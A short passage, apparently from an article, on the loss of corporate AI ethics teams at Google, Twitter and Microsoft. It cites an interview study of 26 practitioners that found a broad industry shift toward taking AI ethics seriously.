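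Attitudes across the industry suggest a smaller loss. Wallach and her co-authors describe a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. Between the interviews, Google's team lost its leaders, and Twitter and Microsoft eliminated their teams. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviews with 26 people can't show whether the industry no longer needed those teams or whether the teams' earlier work had helped cause the shift.
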